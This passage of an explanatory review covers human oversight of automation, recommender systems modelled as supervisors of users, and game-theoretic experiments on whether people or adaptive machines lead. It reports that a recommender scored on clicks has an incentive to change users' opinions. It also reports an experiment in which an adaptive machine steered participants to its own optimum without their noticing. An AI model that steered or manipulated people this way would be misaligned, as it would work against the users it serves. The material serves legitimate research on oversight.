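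Results for drivers are less consistent than those from simulated cockpits. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed. In some experiments, drivers glanced away from the road much more when the automation was on. Some experiments found that it left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving.

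### Taking over after a failure

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes a person monitoring automation slow or unable to take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Each participant worked at one of several levels of automation, from none to full. Then the system failed, and they had to continue by hand.

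People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. Under full automation, they had generally still seen the relevant information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working things out themselves to watching the system do it. Intermediate levels of control reduced this loss of understanding, so researchers came to recommend them.

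Onnasch and colleagues (2014) checked whether this pattern held across 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings match completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

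With more automation, people tended to perform better on routine work (average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments) but worse when the automation broke down and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). Their awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 across 11). The analysts call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further. They found no intermediate degree of automation that kept the benefits without the drawbacks, which casts doubt on the earlier advice.

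They also found that the trade-off was steeper between machines that only gather and analyse information and machines that choose an action, with a tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. An operator who still chooses the action presumably has to keep thinking about the situation. However, only two of the six experiments behind this comparison measured how people coped after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is only suggestive. Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, not its size. A tau of −1 could reflect a delay of half a second or a complete failure to recover.

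Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about complex workplaces apply here too. People seem to perform worse when automation fails in simple tasks, but it is uncertain whether this happens in control rooms, where operators have long training and several colleagues to help them.

### How many errors get through?

An improvement in the machine can be cancelled by a decline in the monitor. Suppose that a person checks 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. Assume that she has the same chance of catching each error, corrects every error she catches, and never changes an output that was right. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong and d is the share of errors she detects, then

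errors that get through = 1,000 × e × (1 − d).

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Share detected | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 5 | 60% | 2 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

If a machine improves from 10 errors in 1,000 to five while its monitor's detection rate falls from 90% to 60%, the number of errors that get through doubles from one to two. When the machine's errors halve, more get through than before if the share the monitor misses more than doubles. For a monitor who started at 90%, that happens when her detection rate drops below 80%. It can't happen with a monitor who caught only 30%, because she already let seven errors through and the machine now makes only five. Inattention can therefore cancel an improvement only if the monitoring was fairly good to start with. A large enough improvement also makes up for any decline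 in monitoring. If the machine makes only one error in 1,000, one gets through even if nobody checks, the same number as when the machine made 10 and the monitor caught 90% of them.

The detection rates here are hypothetical, and the experiments above do not show how far detection falls when a machine's error rate halves. But there is some reason to expect a fall, because the monitor would rarely meet an error. If she checks one output a minute and five in 1,000 are wrong, she meets an error every 200 minutes on average.

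The assumption that she never changes a correct output is generous. Suppose she catches nine of the ten errors but also wrongly changes 1% of the 990 correct outputs. She removes nine errors and adds about ten, so the result is slightly worse than if she had changed nothing. When errors are rare, a supervisor's objections do more good than harm only if she almost never objects to a correct output.

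### Doctors and programmers who use AI

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received correct advice throughout, while the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged about 85% in the first group and about 73% in the second.

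Random assignment makes it likely that the bad advice caused the difference. The course did not fully protect the doctors from it, though without an untrained group the experiment cannot show whether the course helped. Bainbridge was worried about automation that rarely fails, but the advice in this experiment contained errors in half of the cases. Doctors who have already caught a mistake have reason to look for more, so they may check more carefully than doctors who have little reason to check because their chatbot has been right for months.

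Skill loss takes longer to appear and is harder to test. The best-known recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, but they continued to do some examinations without it. The study compared those unassisted examinations with examinations from the three months before the software arrived.

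The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had started using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

This was an observational study, so the investigators did not decide which doctors would be exposed to AI. It can show that detection fell after the software arrived, but not that the software caused the fall. Statistical adjustment can allow for differences the investigators measured, such as patients' age and sex, but other things may have changed at the same time. For example, examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Even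 with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before it was introduced. If a loss of unaided skill were the only change, the software would have made up for slightly less than half of it. A difference in the patients or the workload would more simply explain why detection was lower both with and without the software.

Even if the software was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without the software, or become used to waiting for a highlight on the screen. Either habit would harm patients, but might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how both groups perform without it.

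Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on learning a skill rather than losing one. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time. One short session is weak evidence about a whole career, but the result fits Bainbridge's worry about operators who never run the plant by hand.

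### When does a human check help?

People do catch a machine's errors in some conditions. In Parasuraman and colleagues' simulator, people caught them when monitoring was their only task, and caught more when the automation's reliability varied. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Adding a second crew member did not reduce the errors.

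People sometimes defer to a machine less when they are busy. Bainbridge cites a report by Sinaiko in which operators let a computer assign most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. She also cites an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of conscientiously checking the aid.

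*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the broadest evidence on whether the person adds anything. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It expresses each difference in standard deviations so that tasks scored differently can be compared.

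People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to accept advice about it, whereas weaker ones overrule good advice and accept bad advice.

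This somewhat supports Bainbridge's point about asking a person to judge a machine that does the job better than she can. The type of task also mattered. Combining people and machines reduced performance in tasks that required a decision, such as classifying an image. Combinations did significantly better in tasks that required people to create something, such as a text, but these tasks supplied only a small share of the results.

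The experiments cover AI systems from before mid-2023. Newer systems outperform people at more tasks, so the person would lower average performance in more human-AI combinations. Better explanations or better-trained users might have the opposite effect.

An average score is a poor measure of a supervisor whose job is to prevent a disaster. Suppose a person overrules a machine ten times, making a small mistake nine times and preventing a fatal accident once. Counting correct answers would suggest that she made the system worse, even though the accident she prevented outweighs her nine mistakes. Her value depends on how much worse the machine's rare errors are than her own, and on whether she can still recognise the machine's errors after months in which it was right.

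## Why can a user and a recommender system each be drawn as the other's supervisor?

It is less clear who is meant to supervise in a video feed than in a cockpit or a clinic, because the feed adapts to the viewer and her tastes may also adapt to the feed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models this exchange as a series of rounds. Rakova and Chowdhury used that model to argue that either the viewer or the feed could be the supervisor.

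### One round of the model

The model has four parts. The user's interest, μ, gives every item a number, high if she likes it and low or negative if she does not. The recommender system has an internal model, θ, which usually predicts how she will respond. The items the system shows her are a, and her clicks are c. A subscript t gives the round number.

Suppose a feed shows a user a cooking video and a chess video. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, the user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is her interest in it, so an interest of zero means a 50% chance. If her interest is 0.50 in cooking and 0.20 in chess, the chances are 62% and 55%. Say she clicks on the cooking video and ignores the chess video.

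Her response changes the recommender's model. One of the simulated algorithms, Thompson sampling, keeps a count of clicks and a count of non-clicks for every item, and starts both at one. After this round, the counts are two clicks and one non-click for cooking, and one click and two non-clicks for chess, so the algorithm estimates a 67% chance that she will click on cooking and a 33% chance for chess. These estimates exaggerate the difference because they are based only on her clicks.

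Her interest changes too. Each item in the simulation has a step size between −0.01 and 0.01. Her interest rises by that step if she clicks on the item, and falls by it if she sees the item and doesn't click. With a negative step, clicking lowers her interest. If the steps are 0.002 for cooking and 0.009 for chess, her interest in cooking rises to 0.502 and in chess falls to 0.191. The next round starts from those values. Jiang and colleagues chose this rule for a simulation and did not estimate it from real viewers.

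In general form, the two updates are

θₜ₊₁ depends on θₜ, aₜ and cₜ

μₜ₊₁ depends on μₜ, aₜ and cₜ.

The user and the recommender each have an internal state that the other cannot observe, and each may revise that state after seeing the same items and clicks. Jiang and colleagues describe traditional research on recommender systems as concerned with the update to θ, the recommender's state. If μ, the user's interest, never changed, the recommender could discover her tastes but not alter them, so drawing it as the supervisor of her interest would make no sense.

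### The same rounds, drawn twice

Sheridan's diagram of supervisory control places a display and a controller between the supervisor and the computer. The supervisor reads the display and works the controller. Rakova and Chowdhury fit the four parts of the model into this diagram in two ways.

| Place in Sheridan's diagram | If the user supervises | If the model supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The user | The recommender's model |
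| Display | The recommended items | The user's clicks |
| Controller | The user's clicks | The recommended items |
| Computer | The recommender's model | The user's interest |

When the user is drawn as the supervisor, she looks at a list of videos and responds with clicks that adjust the model, much as the operator of an undersea arm watches a screen and presses buttons. When the model is drawn as the supervisor, her clicks correspond to what is on the screen, and the next list is a command that acts on her interest. The two drawings differ mainly in where a round begins. Lists and clicks alternate for as long as she uses the feed, so a round can be a list and the clicks that follow it, or a set of clicks and the next list. Rakova and Chowdhury conclude that both drawings adequately represent the original model.

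Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) had already used the second drawing in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, where they described the software as the controlling agent and the user as the controlled one.

Some engineers now design recommenders on that basis. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, treat recommendations as the control signal and users' opinions as the thing to control. Their design rewards engagement and penalises polarisation and opinions that drift far from where they would have gone without the controller. If the designer rewards engagement too heavily, the whole system can become unstable. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) extends this work and compares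 controllers that use different patterns of information about the users. These designs are still proposals, and De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) note in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that engineers have not traditionally designed recommenders this way.

Neither drawing fits Sheridan's definition well. His computer acts on a task, such as the valve, for which Rakova and Chowdhury give no counterpart. His supervisor also intervenes only occasionally, whereas each party in the model of Jiang and colleagues acts exactly once per round, so neither is ever left to work alone. The drawings are therefore better evidence that control can go in both directions than that either party's control is supervisory. A viewer who blocks a channel once and then lets the feed choose for a month would come closer to Sheridan's supervisor.

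### The five functions on a video feed

Rakova and Chowdhury quote Sheridan's five functions but do not apply them to each party in turn. The functions are a stricter test than the diagram because they cover what a supervisor does as well as what she is connected to. The table applies them to a viewer and a feed that ranks videos by how likely the viewer is to click on them.

| Function | The viewer | The recommender system |
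|---|---|---|
| Plan | May decide to learn to cook, or may open the app with nothing in mind | Ranks videos by predicted score, usually for the next list only |
| Teach | Clicks, rates and skips, without seeing what the system infers | Shows videos that may change her tastes, whether or not anyone intends it |
| Monitor | Sees the list, but not the model or the videos it left out | Records clicks, viewing time and searches, but not her reasons |
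| Intervene | Can skip, search or leave, but can hardly reprogram the system | Can change the list, but cannot make her stay |
| Learn | Finds out what the feed is good for | Updates its predictions from her behaviour and other people's |

A viewer who has a plan fits the supervisor's planning role better than the recommender does, because most recommenders score a large set of candidates and show the highest-scoring ones. Reinforcement learning, which can choose an item for its effects many rounds later, remains largely experimental in this field, according to De Pasquale and colleagues.

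The viewer's claim to be teaching the system is weaker. An operator who records a position for a robot arm knows what she is recording, but a viewer clicks on a video to watch it, and the system learns from the click as a side effect. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) found that users of most systems could only accept or ignore what they were shown, and had hardly any control over what the system learned about them. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", accepts that a machine learning from people's feedback forms a genuine loop, but objects that such loops are not designed to provide oversight. On that view, the viewer in Rakova and Chowdhury's drawing supplies data but does not supervise the system.

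The system is far better placed to monitor, because it records every click and its monitoring does not lapse over time. But clicks are a poor measure of what a person wants. Burr and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program learned which headlines attracted readers at six news outlets, including the BBC. The researchers then used what it had learned from BBC readers to score 33 outlets, and the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* all scored higher than the BBC. A supervisor that relied only on clicks would therefore have sent people who had chosen to read the BBC to the tabloids.

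Intervention, in Sheridan's sense, includes interrupting the computer and giving it a new goal. The viewer can interrupt at any moment by closing the app, which normally works against the system's goal. While she stays, the system can limit what she does somewhat, for example by showing an advertisement she cannot skip. But she cannot change the system's goal from getting clicks to teaching her to cook, and neither can the model.

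Each party therefore does part of a supervisor's job. The viewer decides whether the exchange continues, and the system does most of the monitoring and adjusting.

### What the arrows leave out

Rakova and Chowdhury's argument shows that the flow of information doesn't determine who supervises whom. The feed responds to the user's clicks, and her clicks respond to the feed. If the feed's response were enough to put the user in charge, her response would put the feed in charge too. Who supervises must depend on something else, and the drawings omit at least three candidates.

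The power to stop is one thing the drawing leaves out. Suppose a feed plays the next video only when the viewer presses a button, and its owners then switch on autoplay, so that the next video starts unless she stops it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the feed has moved from waiting for approval to acting without it. The arrows in the drawing stay the same, because items still lead to responses and responses to new items.

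The arrows in the model of Jiang and colleagues also do not show the recommender's objective. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) compare two versions of a system that chooses posts for a user, which differ only in their objective. In both versions, the posts influence her opinions. One version is scored on her actual clicks. Because her opinions affect what she clicks on, the system can raise its score by changing them, and Everitt and colleagues say that it has an incentive to control them. In their diagrams, such an incentive is possible exactly when a path runs from the system's decision, through her opinions, to its score. The other version is scored on the clicks predicted by a separate model of her original opinions. Changing her opinions does not raise that score, so the incentive disappears.

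Even a diagram that includes the objective can mislead. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) re-examined the version that relies on predicted clicks. They point out that engineers commonly train the prediction model on past clicks from people whom earlier recommendations had influenced. The predictions then reflect that influence, and the system's choices will adapt to the way people's opinions shift. Everitt and colleagues had asked for a model free of this effect, but their diagram doesn't show whether the effect is present.

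Whichever of the two is drawn as the supervisor, the objective comes from outside their interaction. Burr and colleagues observe that the designer chooses the objective and keeps it fixed while the software updates its model of the user. Neither of Rakova and Chowdhury's diagrams includes the company that employs the designer.

The drawings also leave out everyone else who uses the system. Both Jiang and colleagues and Rakova and Chowdhury limit themselves to a single user, and say so. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example of how other users' tastes determine what a system does with information about one person's taste. Peter likes three films. The system finds three other people who liked the same films. All three also liked *Forrest Gump*, so it becomes his top recommendation, and two liked *Pulp Fiction*, which comes next.

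Adding users weakens the symmetry. Peter's clicks are a tiny share of the data on a large platform, while the recommender acts on every user at once. If Peter quits, his loop ends, but the recommender keeps running for the others. Users could greatly change what it learns if they acted together, but nothing in the system helps them coordinate.

### Can something without intentions supervise?

An obvious objection to Rakova and Chowdhury is that a recommender's model cannot supervise anybody because, unlike a human supervisor, it has no intentions, can't be blamed for a bad result and bears no consequences for it. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) mentions blame as a reason to keep a person in the loop of an automated system, since someone who would bear the consequences of a mistake has an incentive to prevent it.

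The usual answer defines the role by what its holder does. Sheridan's functions are already a list of activities, and control engineers have long used "supervisor" for a program that disables events in a factory. Burr and colleagues report a similar proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, changes state by its own rules, and can revise those rules, even if it has no mental states. Floridi and Sanders also call such software a moral agent. Burr and colleagues reply that animals would meet the same conditions, though few people consider them moral agents. This is a reasonable objection to the moral claim, but it does little to weaken the idea of a supervisor without intentions, since a sheepdog can control a flock without being morally responsible for it.

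Kenton and colleagues offer a more exact test, defining an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. By this test, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, since it would not move if the pipe were wider.

The test distinguishes between recommenders that look alike in the drawings. Jiang and colleagues simulated two recommenders with information no real system has. The "Oracle" is given the user's interests and shows her whatever she likes most at the moment. The "Optimal Oracle" is given the step sizes, or how far each click moves her interest, and shows the items with the largest steps, which brings in the most clicks over the long run. If there is room for one video, the Oracle shows cooking, because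 her interest in it is higher, and the Optimal Oracle shows chess, because each click on it moves her interest further.

Now suppose clicking on either kind of video starts to lower her interest in it. The Optimal Oracle drops chess at once, because it was choosing videos for their effect on her interest. The Oracle keeps showing cooking until she is more interested in something else. The Optimal Oracle is steering her interest, while the Oracle only follows it. Jiang and colleagues also simulated a recommender that picks items at random, and by their analysis even that can slowly push a user's interests to extremes, so influencing someone is not enough to count as supervising her.

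If the role is defined by function, the supervisor may turn out to include more than the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before and fail the test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. A recommender's model that stays fixed between updates is like the thermostat, and the process that retrains it does the adapting. Kenton and colleagues add that whether something counts as a decision or an objective depends on which variables the modeller includes. Rakova and Chowdhury's symmetry holds for a diagram of interest, model, items and clicks. If the diagram also includes the engineers who retrain the model and the score they train it on, the recommender's side contains people who have intentions and can be blamed.

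## When a person and an algorithm adapt to each other, which one leads?

Game theory studies situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It defines leading precisely, and it applies to both people and software because it requires only that each party have a goal. In the games below, a person chooses a number h and a machine chooses a number m. Both numbers affect the person's cost, F(h, m), and the machine's cost, G(h, m), and each party tries to keep its own cost low. A party's best response is the choice that minimizes its cost, given what the other party does.

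### Nash, Stackelberg and reverse Stackelberg outcomes

A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither party can gain by changing its choice alone. The pair (h\*, m\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

h\* minimises F(h, m\*) over all h, and m\* minimises G(h\*, m) over all m.

A Nash equilibrium is the natural prediction when both parties choose at once. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play physical games, such as a version of rope-pulling, in which each player tried to save effort. The pairs mostly ended at Nash equilibria. When one person played both sides, one with each hand, they found cooperative solutions instead.

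In a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one party leads and the other follows. The leader chooses while anticipating the follower's best response. If R(h) is the machine's best response to h, a person who leads chooses

the h that minimises F(h, R(h)),

and the machine then plays R(h). The difference from Nash is that she treats the machine's choice as something that will move when she moves.

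In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a rule instead of a single choice. For example, a shop that offers a third shirt free with every two commits to how the price will depend on what the customer buys. If the machine leads this way, it commits to a rule m = r(h). The person then chooses the h that minimises F(h, r(h)), and the machine's best rule is the one that makes G lowest after she responds.

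### A worked example

Let h be the person's number and m the machine's. The machine's cost is G = ½m² − hm + h², which equals ½(m − h)² + ½h². This cost is lowest when both numbers are 0, and for any given h it is lowest when m = h. The person's cost, invented for illustration, is F = ½(h − 1)² + ½m², which is lowest when h = 1 and m = 0.

If the person and the machine choose simultaneously, the person's best response is h = 1 whatever the machine does, and the machine's best response is m = h, so they end at h = m = 1.

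If she leads, she knows that the machine will match her, so she replaces m with h and minimises ½(h − 1)² + ½h², which gives h = 0.5. She sets her own number below 1, the value she prefers, to get a lower number from the machine.

If the machine commits to the rule m = 3h, she minimises ½(h − 1)² + ½(3h)². The minimum is at h = 0.1, because the machine moves three units for every unit she moves towards 1.

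| How they play | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The person leads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| The machine commits to m = 3h | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.025 |

The machine's advantage here comes entirely from the rule. If the machine led by committing to a single number instead, she would still play h = 1, and the machine's best number would still be 1. A steeper rule brings the outcome closer to the machine's ideal. With m = 10h, she plays about 0.01 and the machine's cost falls to 0.004.

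Under this rule, her cost is 0.45, much higher than the 0.25 she would have if she led but lower than the 0.5 of simultaneous play. No rule of this form can raise her cost above 0.5, because she can always choose h = 0, which makes the machine's number 0 too.

### Why the slower party leads

When a platform and its users keep reacting to each other, no rule sets who moves first. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the side that updates less often leads. Strategic classification means scoring or sorting people who may change their behaviour to get a better result, as when loan applicants open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores.

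Suppose one side updates 200 times for every update by the other. The fast side then has time to settle on its best response before the slow side moves again. The result of almost every choice the slow side makes therefore includes the fast side's response, so the slow side does best to choose with that response in mind, which is the leader's problem in a Stackelberg game.

In spam filtering, either side can lead, depending on how often each one adapts. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers study it and write the emails most likely to get past it. The filter leads, so its designers should choose one that will still work after the spammers have adapted. If the designers instead retrain the filter every couple of hours while the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. An email that gets past the current filter is little use if the next version catches it, so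 the spammers do better with emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted to them.

Zrnic and colleagues use an example from Möhlmann and Zalmanson's research on ride-hailing drivers. The platform's software raises fares when few drivers are available. Drivers sometimes agreed to log off together, waited for fares to rise, and then logged on again. The drivers were able to lead the pricing software because it responded faster than they did.

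The mathematical result assumes that the two sides adapt at very different speeds, and the general theorems hold exactly only as the number of fast updates per slow update grows without limit. Both sides must also learn well. Zrnic and colleagues assume "no-regret" learning for the users, which means that over time the users do nearly as well on average as if they had made the best single choice throughout. Users who lead can meet this condition by trial and error, without understanding the algorithm, as long as they judge each choice by what happens after the algorithm has reacted. The platform must also be able to measure how quickly its users adapt, so that it can decide who leads by updating faster or slower than they do.

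The theorems do not cover a person and an algorithm that adapt at similar speeds, and such a pair may never settle. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review of devices that turn brain activity into movement, reports that in some models the whole system becomes unstable when the user and the algorithm adapt at poorly matched rates.

### When both sides gain if users lead

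Zrnic and colleagues prove that, in two standard prediction problems, the platform and its users both do at least as well when the users lead as when the platform does, and sometimes better.

In a simple version, a lender predicts repayment from a score. Applicants can inflate the score by up to two units without changing how well they repay. Suppose the lender's best weight on the score would be 1 without inflation. If everyone inflates by s units, the score predicts repayment less well, so the lender's best weight falls to 1/(1 + s²). The applicants gain s units times that weight.

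If the lender leads, the applicants take the weight as given and inflate by the full two units. The lender anticipates this and sets the weight at 1/5, so the applicants gain 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. If the applicants lead, they take into account that more inflation lowers the weight, so they stop at one unit, where the weight is 1/2 and their gain is 0.5. The lender does better too, since the part of its prediction loss caused by inflation falls from 0.40 to 0.25. If applicants could inflate by at most one unit, it would make no difference who led.

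The model treats all the applicants as one player. But a single applicant among thousands hardly affects the weight, so she has an incentive to inflate by two units while the others hold back. Users in this position can lead only if something coordinates them, as an agreement to log off coordinated the drivers. Zrnic and colleagues tested their theory in computer simulations, which cannot show whether real applicants would hold back.

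### Three experiments with people

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three online experiments that tested these ideas, each with 20 participants. Participants moved a mouse or a finger from side to side to set h to any value from −1 to 1. A bar on the screen showed their current cost, and they were told to keep it as small as possible. They could not see the machine's number. The software swapped left and right at random between trials to stop participants from memorising a good position.

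The machine's cost was G from the worked example, which is lowest when h and m are both zero. The experimenters gave the person a different cost, lowest at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, so their goals were neither the same nor opposite. The table shows what the machine adjusted and the point that play reached or was approaching. The costs in the table are calculated from the formulas at the predicted end points, not averaged from measurements.

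| Experiment | What the machine adjusted | Outcome that play approached | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, slow machine | Its number | Nash | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| 1, fast machine | Its number | The person leads | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Its rule, from an estimate of how the person responds | Each side correctly anticipates the other | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| 3 | Its rule, from its own cost | The machine's ideal | 0.096 | 0 |

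In Experiment 1, the machine repeatedly moved its number a little in whichever direction lowered its own cost. The experimenters varied the size of these steps from zero, which left the number unchanged, to a size at which the machine matched the person at once. At the slowest speed, people ended near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, they ended near the outcome in which the person leads, as Zrnic and colleagues' theory predicts for a fast machine. A slow machine has the opportunity to lead, but this one did not because it never took the person's response into account.

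The machine's speed would not have changed where play settled if participants had adjusted h as though the machine's number were constant. They evidently judged each movement by what the bar did after the machine had reacted.

In Experiment 2, the machine chose m by a rule that depended on the person's choice, h. It changed the rule slightly between trials and measured how much her choice changed to estimate how she responds. Then it adopted the best rule for that estimate and repeated the process. Over ten rounds, the rules moved towards a point at which each party's estimate of how the other responds is correct, although the change in people's choices was not statistically significant. Judged by their own objectives, people did better and the machine did worse. A more accurate estimate of the person's responses did not help the machine, because she was adapting to its rule at the same time.

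Experiment 3 is the most relevant to which side leads. The machine again followed a rule, m = L × h, and began with L = 1. In each round, it played one trial with its current slope L and another with a slightly different slope, then moved L in the direction that lowered its own cost. It did not estimate the person's cost. After ten rounds, people's choices had shifted from the outcome in which they lead to close to the machine's ideal, and the machine's final cost did not differ significantly from the lowest possible.

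The formulas show why a person would stay there. Theory predicts a rule with L = 5/11. With both numbers at zero, moving h slightly to the right would by itself raise her cost at a rate of 2/15. But the machine's number rises by 5/11 as much, which lowers her cost at a rate of 22/75 × 5/11, also 2/15. The two effects cancel, and they also cancel when she moves left, because both reverse. So the bar correctly shows that she cannot do better from where she is.

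Participants thus responded about as well as anyone could to what they saw, but still ended near the outcome that was best for the machine. Their calculated costs at that outcome were 20% higher than when they led, though a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a recommender steers a viewer by changing her interests. In Experiment 3, the experimenters had fixed the participants' goal, so the result shows that a machine can also steer people without changing their preferences, by changing what happens when they act on them. An auditor who looked only for changes in users' tastes would miss this kind of steering.

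The evidence has limits. Twenty people are too few to treat "not significantly different" as "the same", and the final slopes of the machine's rule differed from the predicted 5/11. The sessions lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and few people would work out in that time that a rule existed, let alone try to change it. Chasnov and colleagues, who published the work in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, point out that a person who did reason about the rule could cancel the machine's advantage, and that the machine could then reason one step further, and so on indefinitely. They did not see this happen. They also ran variations with different starting rules, ideal points for the machine and shapes of cost.

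### Later experiments

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), from the same University of Washington laboratory, extended Experiment 1 by giving the person, the machine or both two numbers to control instead of one. Each version had 30 participants. The game again reached the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly and the outcome in which the person leads when it adapted quickly.

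Another 30 people saw a grid of shaded dots showing what their cost would be at nearby positions, instead of a single cost. Their choices moved towards the Nash equilibrium, and at a medium machine speed their costs rose. This is probably because the grid showed costs for the machine's current numbers, as if the machine would not react. Someone who follows the grid treats the machine as fixed, as a player in a Nash equilibrium does. Separate groups used the two displays in separate experiments, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that a display giving a supervisor accurate information about the present can make it harder to anticipate a machine that adapts.

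A machine can use almost the same method as in Experiment 3 to benefit the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), a machine searched for the point that was best for the person, although it could observe only her actions, not her cost. One intended use is a powered exoskeleton, which should save its wearer energy but usually cannot measure how much she uses.

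The person chose h, the machine chose m, and the person tried to minimize ½h² + ½m², which is lowest when both numbers are zero. The machine kept a guess at the best pair. It first held m at its guess and used the h the person chose as its new guess for h. In a second trial, it made m rise and fall with h. The person could now reduce m by changing h, so the h she settled on showed which way m should move. In theory, once the guess for h is right, the error in m halves with every round. Eighty people played this version and another 60 played versions with more numbers, and the machine's guesses consistently approached the right answer.

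This machine, like the one in Experiment 3, varied its rule and learned from the response, but it was built to reduce a different party's cost. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, 2026) appears to present the same 80-person experiment, so it is not an independent confirmation. None of these follow-ups repeats Experiment 3.

In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, 20 people did a wrist-movement task with and without a robot's help, while the robot estimated each person's cost function from their behaviour. For a typical participant, the estimates settled in about 20 seconds. This suggests that a person's side of such an interaction can be stable enough for a machine to learn quickly, but it does not show that the machine could use what it learned against them.

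### Two learners with different goals

Participants in these experiments always knew exactly how well they were doing, but someone who uses a chatbot or a film service learns what she likes by trying things, and one good or bad result may be luck. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies two parties who both must learn this way and whose goals differ. In the paper, the leader is whoever acts first in each round, so the user leads when she types a prompt to a chatbot, and the software leads when a recommender system shows her a list.

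One of their numerical examples can be applied to a chatbot. The user can write a short prompt or a detailed one, and the chatbot can reply in one of two styles. The table shows the average reward for each.

| | Reply in style 1 | Reply in style 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | User 0.6, chatbot 0.4 | User 0.2, chatbot 0 |
| Detailed prompt | User 0.5, chatbot 0.3 | User 0.4, chatbot 0.2 |

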